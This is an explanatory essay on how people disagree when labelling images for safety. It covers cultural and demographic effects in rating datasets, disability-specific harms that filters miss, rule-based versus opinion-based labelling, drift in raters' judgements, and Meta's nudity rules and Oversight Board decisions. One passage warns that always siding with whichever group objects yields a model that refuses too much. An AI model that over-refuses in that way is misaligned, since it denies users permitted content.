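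The British board is sometimes more lenient than the American one. *The King's Speech* (2010), a drama about George VI's stammer, also had an R rating in the United States, because of a scene of swearing. The British board gave it a 12A, which admits children under 12 with an adult. The two films therefore share a category in the United States but are two categories apart in Britain.

Some of the difference comes from the scales. France has no category between 12 and 16, so an examiner who thinks a film suits 14-year-olds has to round up or down. The boards are also small groups that apply written guidelines, and their decisions may not match what the public thinks. But the examiners watched the same films, so the difference can't come from their having different images in mind.

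### Does culture matter once age, gender and ethnicity are known?

Answers might differ between countries mainly because of who responds rather than because of culture, for example if a survey reaches mostly young men in one country and older women in another. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate cultural differences from demographic ones. They searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from, and found eight.

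Only two of the eight datasets, DIVE and CulturalFrames, concern generated images. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries about pictures of their own country's customs, including whether the pictures were stereotyped. Two more datasets contain ratings of conversations with chatbots, three contain ratings of offensive or hateful text, and the last is Jiang and colleagues' survey, which appears as Severity.

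Saakyan and colleagues defined culture using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar values form zones, even if they aren't neighbours. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone.

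The researchers then fitted a multilevel model, a regression that allows for the fact that some raters are strict in general and some items are worse than others. In simplified form:

H = β + D + C + u + v + e

Here H is one rater's score for one item and β is the overall average. D adjusts for the rater's demographics and C for the rater's cultural zone. u is the rater's remaining strictness, v is the item's severity, and e is the residual. If C matters, including it should improve the fit and leave less unexplained variation in u.

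| Dataset | What people rated | Variation between raters explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone | Culturally sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% | not calculated |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% | not calculated |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
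| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| D3 | Offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 5.6% | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Written scenarios | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Average | | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.5% |

Adding raters' cultural zone to a model that already included their demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where 97% of raters came from a single zone, and DIVE.

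Culture has a real but small effect. On average it explains about 5% of the variation between raters, about the same as demographics. Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture falls to about 3%. The 18% in CulturalFrames is hard to interpret because its raters judged different pictures in each country. Nayak and colleagues found that raters flagged stereotypes most often in pictures of Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran. This may be because Japanese and Iranian raters are stricter, or because the models draw Japan and Iran worse.

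In DIVE, the dataset closest to a developer's task, adding culture to a model that already included demographics did not improve it, perhaps because the two overlap. Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to cultural zones by birthplace. People born in the African-Islamic zone gave scores about a third of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people born in English-speaking countries, but that gap nearly halved when the model also accounted for ethnicity, age and gender. DIVE could also understate the difference between countries, because its raters were born in about 50 countries but lived in just two. Someone who was born in Lagos and lives in London may judge pictures differently from someone who never left Lagos.

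The percentages in the table are shares of the differences in raters' general strictness, which make up only about a fifth of all the variation in DIVE's scores. Demographics explain about 2% of the total variation, and birthplace at most 1%. More than half of the total comes from particular people's reactions to particular pictures, along with slips and changes of mood, rather than from raters' general strictness or pictures' general severity.

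### Pictures that only one culture would reject

The regression adds the same adjustment to every score from a given zone, so it can show that one zone is stricter than another but not that people in two equally strict zones object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided the map of values into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. A developer whose raters all came from the other three quadrants would judge such an item safe.

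For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in a quadrant would object, then multiplied it by the probabilities that most people in each of the other quadrants would not. They counted the item as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5. A quadrant needed at least three raters for that item, and those raters could not all share a gender, an age group or, where the data allowed, an ethnicity.

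By this measure, 123 (13.9%) of the 887 DIVE pictures with enough ratings were culturally sensitive. The average across six datasets was about 10%. In 85 cases the objection came from raters in the quadrant with traditional and survival values. But in 27 cases only raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant objected, so a developer could not find all these pictures by asking only the most conservative raters.

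Saakyan and colleagues counted any DIVE score above 0 as "unsafe", because they considered a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They therefore treated someone who found a picture very slightly offensive the same as someone who found it appalling.

The method can also call a picture culturally sensitive by chance. Suppose that every rater, whatever their culture, has an even chance of objecting to a picture, and that two quadrants have three raters each. By my calculation, the method would call that picture culturally sensitive about 22% of the time with a threshold of 0.5, and about 3% of the time with a threshold of 0.7. DIVE consists largely of disputed pictures, so many of them may be close to that even chance. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the average rate fell from about 10% to about 3%, and DIVE's fell to 5.6%. These lower figures are safer estimates, though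 they probably still include some pictures flagged by chance.

On the other hand, the definition leaves out pictures on which two quadrants disagree with the other two. It also treats each quadrant as one culture, although Orthodox Europe and East Asia can fall into the same quadrant. The true share of pictures on which cultures disagree could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

### Harms that standard filters do not cover

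Communities within one country can also have standards that outsiders don't share. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, examined how image models depict people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. The researchers used 400 prompts per community, written by its members to show how they would like to appear in everyday activities. They gave each prompt to three models, producing 2,400 pictures in total.

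Disability experts drew up six kinds of harm for each community, and two advocacy organisations helped refine them. Pictures of blind people broke the guidelines if, for example, they showed mechanical-looking eyes, a blindfold or a cane used wrongly. Pictures meant to show people with dwarfism broke them if they made adults look like children, turned them into fantasy characters or left them out.

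The automatic filters LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 passed all 2,400 pictures as safe. The experts found that 32.2% of the pictures for the blind and low-vision community broke its guidelines, as did 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism. The filters were applying a different policy, which didn't cover details such as canes or beards. The listed harms are all misrepresentations and none involves nudity or gore, so we can't tell from these results how well the filters detect explicit images.

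Before labelling the whole collection, the researchers tested agreement on a sample of 100 pictures. Kappa was 0.65 for the blindness guidelines and 0.97 for the dwarfism guidelines, the highest for any safety labels discussed so far. Yet most raters who had never read the guidelines would probably accept a cheerful picture of a blind man cooking in a blindfold. A panel using the guidelines and a panel without them could each agree almost perfectly and still give that picture opposite labels.

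Even the agreement score of 0.97 measures only how consistently experts applied a written standard. The researchers used experts to spare community members from seeing offensive pictures, so nobody measured whether people with dwarfism agree with one another about these pictures. Because agreement on the sample was high, a single expert labelled each of the remaining pictures, which is easier to defend where agreement was 0.97 than where it was 0.65.

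Such a standard is also hard to teach to a filter. When Xu and colleagues gave existing filters and general-purpose models only the guidelines, many did worse than random guessing. Worked examples and more specific questions helped. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.50 for blindness and 0.78 for dwarfism, compared with about 0.9 for filters that look for conventional harms. A score of 1 means that a filter catches every harmful picture and raises no false alarms. Smaller models improved after training on fewer than 100 examples, but they did worse when the researchers added or removed a kind of harm, so each revision of the guidelines might require new training.

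### Asking people to find the failures

Xu and colleagues began with a fixed list of harms, whereas Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, let local people suggest their own. The team worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. After workshops on AI safety, more than 500 participants, mostly students, wrote prompts, looked at the pictures that several models produced, and reported the harmful ones. They submitted 26,139 pairs of prompt and picture.

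Few of these were sexually explicit; stereotypes and bias were the most common complaint. When the form's categories didn't fit, participants could choose "other" and explain. Some of them objected to pictures of people entering a Hindu temple in sandals, a Sikh man smoking beside the Golden Temple, or the Indian flag used as a sofa cover. A participant in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking an old person's hand, but by local custom the child would touch the elder's feet. During a workshop, some Nigerian participants called a picture of a cat's eye harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft.

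A rater in Ohio who passes the temple picture may simply not know that people remove their shoes in a temple, and might change the label if told. Developers could reduce this kind of disagreement by giving raters more information. That wouldn't reduce disagreement over the cat's eye, because a rater could learn about the association with witchcraft and still see no reason to keep cats out of pictures.

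These reports can't show how common either kind is. The organisers asked participants to look for failures and encouraged them to draw on local life, and the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid them per prompt. Supervisors checked the submissions, but no second group rated the same pictures, either in the same country or in another. Each picture in the collection offended at least one person, but we don't know how many others in that person's community would agree.

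### Guessing a person's view from their group

Comparisons like these can encourage stereotypes. A developer who reads that Egyptians rank sexual content as more severe than Vietnamese people do may start to assume that every Egyptian user objects strongly to it. Jiang and colleagues warn against this, and they decline to speculate about why countries differ. Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of a group is known as the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier paper led by the computational linguist Matthias Orlikowski, found that raters' demographics did not improve a model's predictions when the model already had each rater's identity.

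Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety, and trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same person, its predictions were slightly better if it was also given that person's age, gender, race and education, and much better if it was given an identification number instead. For new people, the demographic details hardly helped.

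The small improvement for familiar raters was misleading because it came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her. For combinations that many people shared, the gain was minimal. The model could learn individual habits well, so its failure with new people suggests that the four characteristics carried little information about their ratings.

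The evidence is mixed. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted individual ratings better with demographic information than without it. They also used raters' answers to questions about online content, which may be more informative than age or race. Orlikowski and colleagues' raters were all American and rated only text, so their results don't show whether country would help predict ratings of images.

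Some researchers nevertheless use language models to stand in for people from different groups. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues gave models a written prompt and a demographic profile and asked how safe the prompt was. They report a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o, but no human rated anything in that part of the study, so the figure measures the model's consistency. Saakyan and colleagues, however, compared models with human raters. On the one dataset they tested that covered all four quadrants, none of their four fairly small models consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

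The objection is a good reason not to assign anyone a standard based on nationality, and it is one argument for personalised safety training, in which a model adapts to the limits each user sets. It is a weaker reason to ignore where raters come from, because a group average can be useless for predicting one person's judgement and still show that a panel has missed something. A panel without any Indians is less likely to notice the sandals, even though Indians don't all think alike.

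Finding such a difference doesn't settle what to do about it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that a developer who always sides with whichever group objects would end up with a model that refuses too much. Jiang and colleagues add that a norm can be widely accepted in a country and still be wrong, and give the example of places where people accept the death penalty for homosexuality.

A developer also cannot represent a country with one person, because people from the same country disagree a lot even on simpler questions. The three raters who judged each CulturalFrames picture came from the country it depicted, and nearly all of them had grown up and still lived there. Yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.28 for image quality and 0.32 for how well the picture matched the prompt. If a developer replaced one of two Californian raters with an Egyptian, most of the disagreement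 between the pair would probably be personal rather than cultural. Identifying the cultural part would take dozens of raters from each place.

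## Are descriptions of an image steadier than judgements of its harm, and do judgements drift?

A developer who cannot hire dozens of raters from every country can ask the raters they have a different question. Raters may agree more when they record what a picture shows, or apply a rule someone else wrote, than when they say how harmful they find the picture.

### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

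Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, compared instructions that invite raters' own views with instructions that impose one view. They call the first kind "descriptive" because the answers describe what raters believe. The word has a different meaning in "descriptive label", which is a label that records what an image shows.

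They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

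Only the detailed guidelines improved agreement. People given just a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. An image developer who defines "unsafe" in one sentence may therefore be collecting raters' own opinions. Detailed guidelines could help less with explicit images, because raters already agree more about nudity than about hate.

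If raters disagree under a detailed rule, either someone has misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose makers never chose whether to survey raters' opinions or have them apply a policy consistently, because the resulting datasets do neither.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that even when guidelines are detailed, raters seldom record which clause they relied on. If a developer later dropped a clause about underwear, for example, they would not know which pictures to relabel.

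### Letting software apply the rule

A developer could go further and ask raters only for facts, then have a program turn them into verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether this produces the verdicts that people would reach. They wrote four mock rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each version of the task.

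In the factual version, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a rater reported any feature. In the other version, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The factual version produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the two versions for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63% for the meals whose features raters disagreed about most.

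Disagreement about the facts doesn't explain the gap, because any vagueness in the features should affect both versions equally. Raters who knew the rule might have been imagining a different setting, so another group was told that the clothes were for an office or school, still without being shown the rule. A gap remained. It also made little difference whether raters gave their verdict before or after reporting the features.

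Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. If so, the gap might be smaller for generated images, because a verdict can't harm an invented person. All the raters came from one crowdsourcing website, so the size of the gap may differ for other people or other rules.

The gap carried over to trained models. The researchers trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels, or from discarding at least half of the data.

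In these results, people's direct verdicts count as the right answer. If a developer's policy is "no exposed genitals, whatever the context", the factual labels are the right ones. But if the aim is to reject what people would reject, a model that rejects every image with an exposed breast may be harsher than the raters who supplied its labels.

### A scheme based on body parts

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) used a labelling scheme of this kind in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*. They regarded nudity as a category with clear guidelines, unlike bleeding or an artist's style. For those, they had people rank pictures instead. For nudity, they generated 1,000 pictures from 100 prompts such as "a photo of a naked body" and asked five raters to choose from five labels.

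| Label | Main test in the guidelines | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts | Genitals, anus or female breasts are visible | Nudity |
| Covered body parts, not safe | These parts are partly covered, but not in a "safe or proper context" | Nudity |
| Covered body parts, somewhat safe | These parts are partly covered in a socially acceptable situation, such as a beach | Not nudity |
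| Safe for children | The picture has no sexual connotation | Not nudity |
| Weird, low quality | The picture is blurred or hard to classify | Left out |

Only the first label is close to pure description. The researchers drew the line between nudity and everything else between the two "covered" labels, which raters can tell apart only by judging what is proper.

Kim and colleagues report that the guidelines raised agreement, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, no better than the RISE researchers' agreement on nudity. The figure is also uncertain, because the five raters gave 650 responses on 450 different pictures, so at most 200 pictures were rated by more than one person. Randolph's kappa for the same answers was 0.67. It assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often, so it is higher than Fleiss' kappa when raters use some labels much more than others.

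The guidelines become harder to apply with pictures like these:

| Picture | What the guidelines leave open | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a sheer blouse | Whether a breast visible through fabric is exposed or covered | If exposed, it counts as nudity. If covered, the setting decides. |
| A mother breastfeeding | Whether the baby's head counts as cover | If it does, the picture can pass as socially acceptable. If not, it counts as nudity in any setting. |
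| A nude in a painting or cartoon | Whether a drawn body part is "exposed", since the guidelines mention artworks only for partly covered bodies | If so, a museum's nudes count as nudity. |
| A fully dressed adult in a suggestive pose | Which label applies, since no listed part is partly covered but the picture has a sexual connotation | No label clearly fits. |

Two raters could see exactly the same things in the breastfeeding picture and still choose opposite labels.

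A more detailed guideline could settle all four cases, for example by counting anything visible through fabric as exposed, exempting breastfeeding, treating drawings like photographs and ignoring poses. Raters would then agree more, but only because its writer had already decided what should be acceptable. For instance, Kim and colleagues' guidelines list female breasts but not male ones, and raters have to apply that distinction even if they think it is unfair.

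This trade can be worth making because written rules, including the nudity rules that platforms publish, let outsiders see a value judgement and object to it. They can't do that if the judgement exists only in two raters' heads. But Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the one view to impose may disregard minority views. A small panel following a detailed rule may represent only the opinion of the person who wrote the rule.

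### When unsafe pictures become rare

Labels can also change while the pictures and the rule stay the same. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared two groups, of 60 and 44 people, who rated items from the same set of 30 for harm. One group also had prompts that drew on their own experience, and its average rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 for the other group. The results don't show whether the prompts helped people notice harms they would have missed or hinted that the researchers wanted higher scores.

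The mix of items can shift labels too. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, the researchers then reduced that share in steps, to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing an even mix didn't change how they labelled the dots.

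The researchers then tried to stop the effect. In one study they told students beforehand that blue dots would become rarer. In another they asked some students to be consistent and offered others a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The shift appeared every time, though it seems to have been weaker with the bonus. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

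The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. In a study with 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rarer began to see neutral faces as threatening more often. In the last study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

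This could matter to a developer who collects labels in repeated rounds while a model improves. Suppose half of the test pictures from the first version are explicit, but only 6% of those from the tenth. Raters who accepted a picture of a bikini in the first round may flag a similar one in the tenth. The developer would then underestimate how much safer the model had become. If the new labels were used for training, the model would learn to avoid bikinis too, and raters might start flagging bare shoulders.

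No published experiment seems to have tested for this drift in people who label the successive outputs of an image model, so it remains a conjecture there. Asking for descriptions would not necessarily prevent drift, because "blue" is a descriptive label. A label with a sharper boundary, such as "visible nipple", leaves fewer borderline cases whose labels could drift.

Many studies have also found an effect in the opposite direction. People who search X-rays or luggage for something rare usually become less willing to report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind. But smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. The shift was bigger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right.

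Feedback may explain much of the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people doing a classification task became stricter about what belonged in the rare category when they got feedback, and broadened the category when they didn't. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of X-ray diagnosis, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing.

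Image raters seldom get feedback on each picture, because often nobody knows the right answer. That makes their task more like judging dots, and makes them more likely to widen what they count as a violation. But finding one exposed breast in a picture of a crowded beach is a visual search task, so the same raters could miss rare violations while flagging more borderline poses.

The size of any drift is hard to predict. It was small in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, where people judged which symptoms count as illness. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments in which people's judgements of body size drifted for women but not for men. If image safety followed that pattern, raters would grow stricter about pictures of women but not of men.

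### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can check for drift by having raters relabel some of the same pictures later. Relabelling can also help separate careless mistakes from differences of opinion.

If two raters share exactly the same standard but each clicks the wrong label on 10% of pictures at random, these slips alone will make them disagree on 18% of the pictures. Each will also contradict their own earlier labels on 18%. The policy raters who labelled the DIVE pictures disagreed with one another on about 29% of them. If each had contradicted their own earlier labels on only 5%, most of that disagreement would have come from different standards or different readings of the policy.

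*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known earlier work on hate speech that tested whether raters agreed with themselves. It argues that this check is especially useful for subjective tasks, because a rater can be consistent even when nobody else agrees with them.

Recent studies suggest that people repeat rule-governed labels more reliably than interpretive ones. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one researcher labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents in rounds weeks or months apart. Where phrases recurred, the labels matched at least 99% of the time. The researcher calls this an upper bound because stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

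In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and chose one of seven causal functions for each. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Someone who relabels images might similarly notice the same bare shoulder both times but change their mind about whether it is suggestive. However, the study followed only one reader and used text, not images.

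*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a larger study, also points to time as a factor. It compared labels that different people gave to the same tweets. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower when they labelled it more than a day apart. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when the raters were under academic pressure, so tiredness or haste could explain the lower agreement just as well as a change in their standards.

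Image studies could easily copy the design of *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about social influence among teenagers. Each rater labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without seeing their earlier answers. A changed label would not always be a mistake, because raters may become more competent with practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this effect with a similar before-and-after comparison.

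### American attitudes since 1973

A population's judgements can change over decades. Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether pornography should be illegal for everyone, illegal only for people under 18, or legal. According to the Institute for Family Studies, the most common answer has always been to ban it only for under-18s. *Changing Attitudes Toward Pornography* (Squires, 2026), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that 40% wanted a total ban in 1980, and that by 2021 this share had fallen by more than 15 points while support for banning it only for under-18s had risen by more than 15 points, to nearly 65%.

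Moral views have moved in both directions. The polling company Gallup has asked each year since 2001 whether various behaviours are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Acceptance of pornography rose sharply to 43% in 2018 (America Magazine, 2018) but had fallen to 35% by 2025 (Baptist Standard, *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*). The news site Zeale reported that 64% called it morally wrong in 2026. Young men's views about access have changed even faster. *Young Men Increasingly Support Restrictions on Online Pornography* (Survey Center on American Life, 2025) found that the share of men aged 18 to 24 who wanted online pornography to be harder to access rose from 43% in 2021 to nearly two-thirds in 2025.

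A survey's answer options can affect its results as much as the passage of years. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say that viewing pornography is not a moral issue, and 32% did. 52% called it morally wrong, 12 points fewer than in Gallup's poll the same year. PRRI's *Americans' Views on Pornography* reports that 52% want pornography to be illegal "in most or in all cases", about twice the share that chose a total ban in the General Social Survey in 2021. Someone who wants to ban it only for children could reasonably choose either of PRRI's main answers.

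No one in these surveys saw a picture or answered a question about what an image model should produce. A 1973 photograph of intercourse still shows intercourse, so the label "explicit" would not need to change, though "unsafe" might. Even for evaluative labels, the change over a few years is small compared with the disagreement at any one time. Acceptance of pornography in Gallup's polls fell by eight points in seven years, while two Americans picked at random in 2026 would have had about a 46% chance of disagreeing on whether pornography is morally wrong.

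## Do platforms, moderators and automatic filters apply one standard?

Despite years of writing rules about what people may post, platforms still do not apply one standard to nudity. A picture that one company allows can break another's rules, and it can count as "near nude" under one of a company's policies but not under another. Moderators, who rate posts against a policy and decide whether they stay up, can also disagree, with three passing a picture that a fourth rejects. Automatic filters, which often decide before any person looks, make further mistakes, and some make far more on pictures of women than on pictures of men.

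### The written rules

Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, which applies to Facebook and Instagram, is one of the company's Community Standards (a name unrelated to the norms that American jurors apply). It first bars users from posting photographs or digital images that show genitals, an anus, buttocks in close-up or a female nipple. It then gives a long list of exceptions and partial restrictions, most of which depend on context.

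| Picture | What Meta's policy says to do |
|---|---|
| A topless woman posing on a beach | Remove it |
| A woman breastfeeding, or protesting topless | Allow it, sometimes with a warning or an age limit |
| A nipple in a post about checking for breast cancer | Allow it with a warning |
| A topless woman with her nipples blurred | Show it only to adults |
| A photograph of a painted nude | Show it only to adults, with a warning |
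| A digital image of a nude that looks like an oil painting | Remove it |

The last two rows matter for image generators. Meta exempts "real world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures, but it treats digital images as nudity whether or not they look real. Under these rules, Meta can leave up a visitor's photograph of a nude painting in a museum but should remove an AI-generated imitation of it, even if the two look almost identical.

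Meta can also do more than remove an image or show it to everyone. For example, it shows some images only to adults. If a developer labeled everything Meta removes as unsafe and everything else as safe, a painted nude shown only to adults would get the same label as a photograph of a dog.

Some of the rules are very precise. Meta bans pictures of someone squeezing a woman's breast, and defines squeezing as "a grabbing motion with curved fingers" that leaves marks and visibly changes the breast's shape. Meta applies a stricter version of its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy to advertisements, where it forbids even sexually suggestive positions. It says the policy is stricter because the people who see its advertisements have varying cultural sensitivities. Meta can therefore accept a picture as a post but reject it as an advertisement.

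X, formerly Twitter, is much more permissive. Since 2024 it has officially allowed adults to post consensually made nude and sexual content, including AI-generated images, if they label it and keep it out of prominent places such as profile pictures. The imaginary couple's photograph from the comparison of national laws could stay on X but would break Meta's rules, although both companies operate under the same national laws.

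Platforms choose most of the rules they enforce on nude and intimate images, and governments rarely ask them to remove such images. Meta (2025) counted 680 orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content on Instagram. Five concerned intimate images of adults, and ordinary nudity was not among the types of illegality listed.

### Three disputes about Meta's rules

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post, but only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations.

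The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* was about a pink poster that a Brazilian user put on Instagram during a breast cancer campaign in October 2020. It had eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A filter trained to detect nudity removed it. Facebook (now Meta) already had a written exception for breast cancer awareness, but its system had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture.

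The company restored the post that December, after the Board had taken the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed. It held that the exception covered the post and noted that Instagram's guidelines did not mention the exception. It asked the company to let users appeal a filter's decision to a person and to audit a representative sample of automated removals.

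The poster did show nipples, so the filter's verdict was correct as a description. It was still a mistake because of the surrounding words, which a filter that looks only for body parts would ignore.

Meta says that it improved its detection of such posts in July 2021, and that in four weeks of 2023 the change sent human reviewers 1,000 posts that it would previously have removed. Mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) deals with 15 more posts, which users in 11 countries published in October and November 2024. Some were drawings of symptoms, others showed mastectomy scars or nipple tattoos, and four were photographs with personal stories. Meta had removed all 15 and restored them once the Board asked. The Board said that Meta had still not addressed the Board's recommendation about audits.

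The Board issues short decisions of this kind only when Meta has already admitted an error, so all 15 involve mistakes. They show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) reveals more about moderators. An American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary posted two pictures of themselves on Instagram. In one, both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the other, one of them was bare-chested, with their hands over their nipples. In the captions, the couple said that this person would soon have surgery to create a flatter chest, and asked for donations.

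Three users reported the first picture, and moderators found nothing wrong with it. After a fourth report, another moderator removed it. Moderators cleared the second picture twice before a third moderator removed it. The couple appealed both removals, but reviewers left the pictures down. Meta later conceded that neither picture had broken any rule.

Under this process, each new report makes wrongful removal more likely, because a single rejection removes a post but an approval doesn't prevent another review. Suppose each moderator has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable picture. The chance that the picture is removed is then 10% after one review and 34% after four independent reviews. A picture that annoys people, or that someone reports maliciously, therefore faces a stricter standard than an identical picture that nobody reports.

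The moderators had removed the pictures for sexual solicitation, not nudity. Under Meta's internal guidance, a link to a fundraising page could count as an offer, and a bare breast covered by a hand counted as a sexually suggestive pose. The nudity policy allowed topless pictures if something covered the nipples. By covering their nipples, the couple followed the nudity policy but met part of the test for sexual solicitation.

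The Board also criticised the nudity policy itself. Moderators had to decide whether a nipple was female and whether the person was transgender or non-binary, because the same nipple could be forbidden on one person and allowed on another. For some pictures, they also had to judge the extent of surgical scars. Meta's guidance contained at least 18 further factors about nipples and the exceptions for them. The Board recommended clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender, but its members disagreed about whether that required a gender-neutral rule. Some doubted that Meta could deal with non-consensual intimate images without treating men's and women's bodies differently. Meta's current policy still refers to "female nipples".

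The third dispute, in the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), concerned two AI-generated nude pictures. One resembled an Indian public figure, seen from behind with her face visible. The other resembled an American public figure, with someone groping her breast. Meta left up the picture of the Indian figure. A user had reported it as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so it closed automatically, as did the user's appeal. Meta automatically removed the picture of the American figure because its specialists had already judged an identical one and added it to a bank of forbidden images.

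The Board found that both pictures broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and that Meta should have removed them. Only the picture of the American woman also broke the nudity policy, because of the rule about squeezing. The Indian woman's buttocks were bare, but the picture did not meet Meta's definition of a "close-up".

Meta had relied on news reports when it added the American picture to the bank. The press had not reported on the Indian picture, and Meta added it only after the Board asked why it had not. The difference in treatment therefore depended partly on press coverage. The Board argued that the harm in both cases came from the lack of consent, so it wanted Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".

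### The disputes of 2026

Meta had still not made that change when the Oversight Board decided the *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* case in June 2026. The eight-second video shows a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user said it was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend. Meta left it up but restricted it to adults.

Three of Meta's policies use the term "near nudity", and Meta told the Board that the woman was near nude under only one of them. The policy on sexual exploitation counts lingerie as near nudity because intimate pictures shared without consent often show it, while the nudity policy doesn't because counting it would remove many harmless posts. Meta added that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and argued that an AI-generated sexual impersonation should count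 as non-consensual by default.

Meta's two definitions are inconsistent, but they serve different purposes. A company that used one definition for both would have to either remove a clothes shop's picture of underwear or leave up a similar picture posted by a vengeful former partner, unless it had another way to tell them apart.

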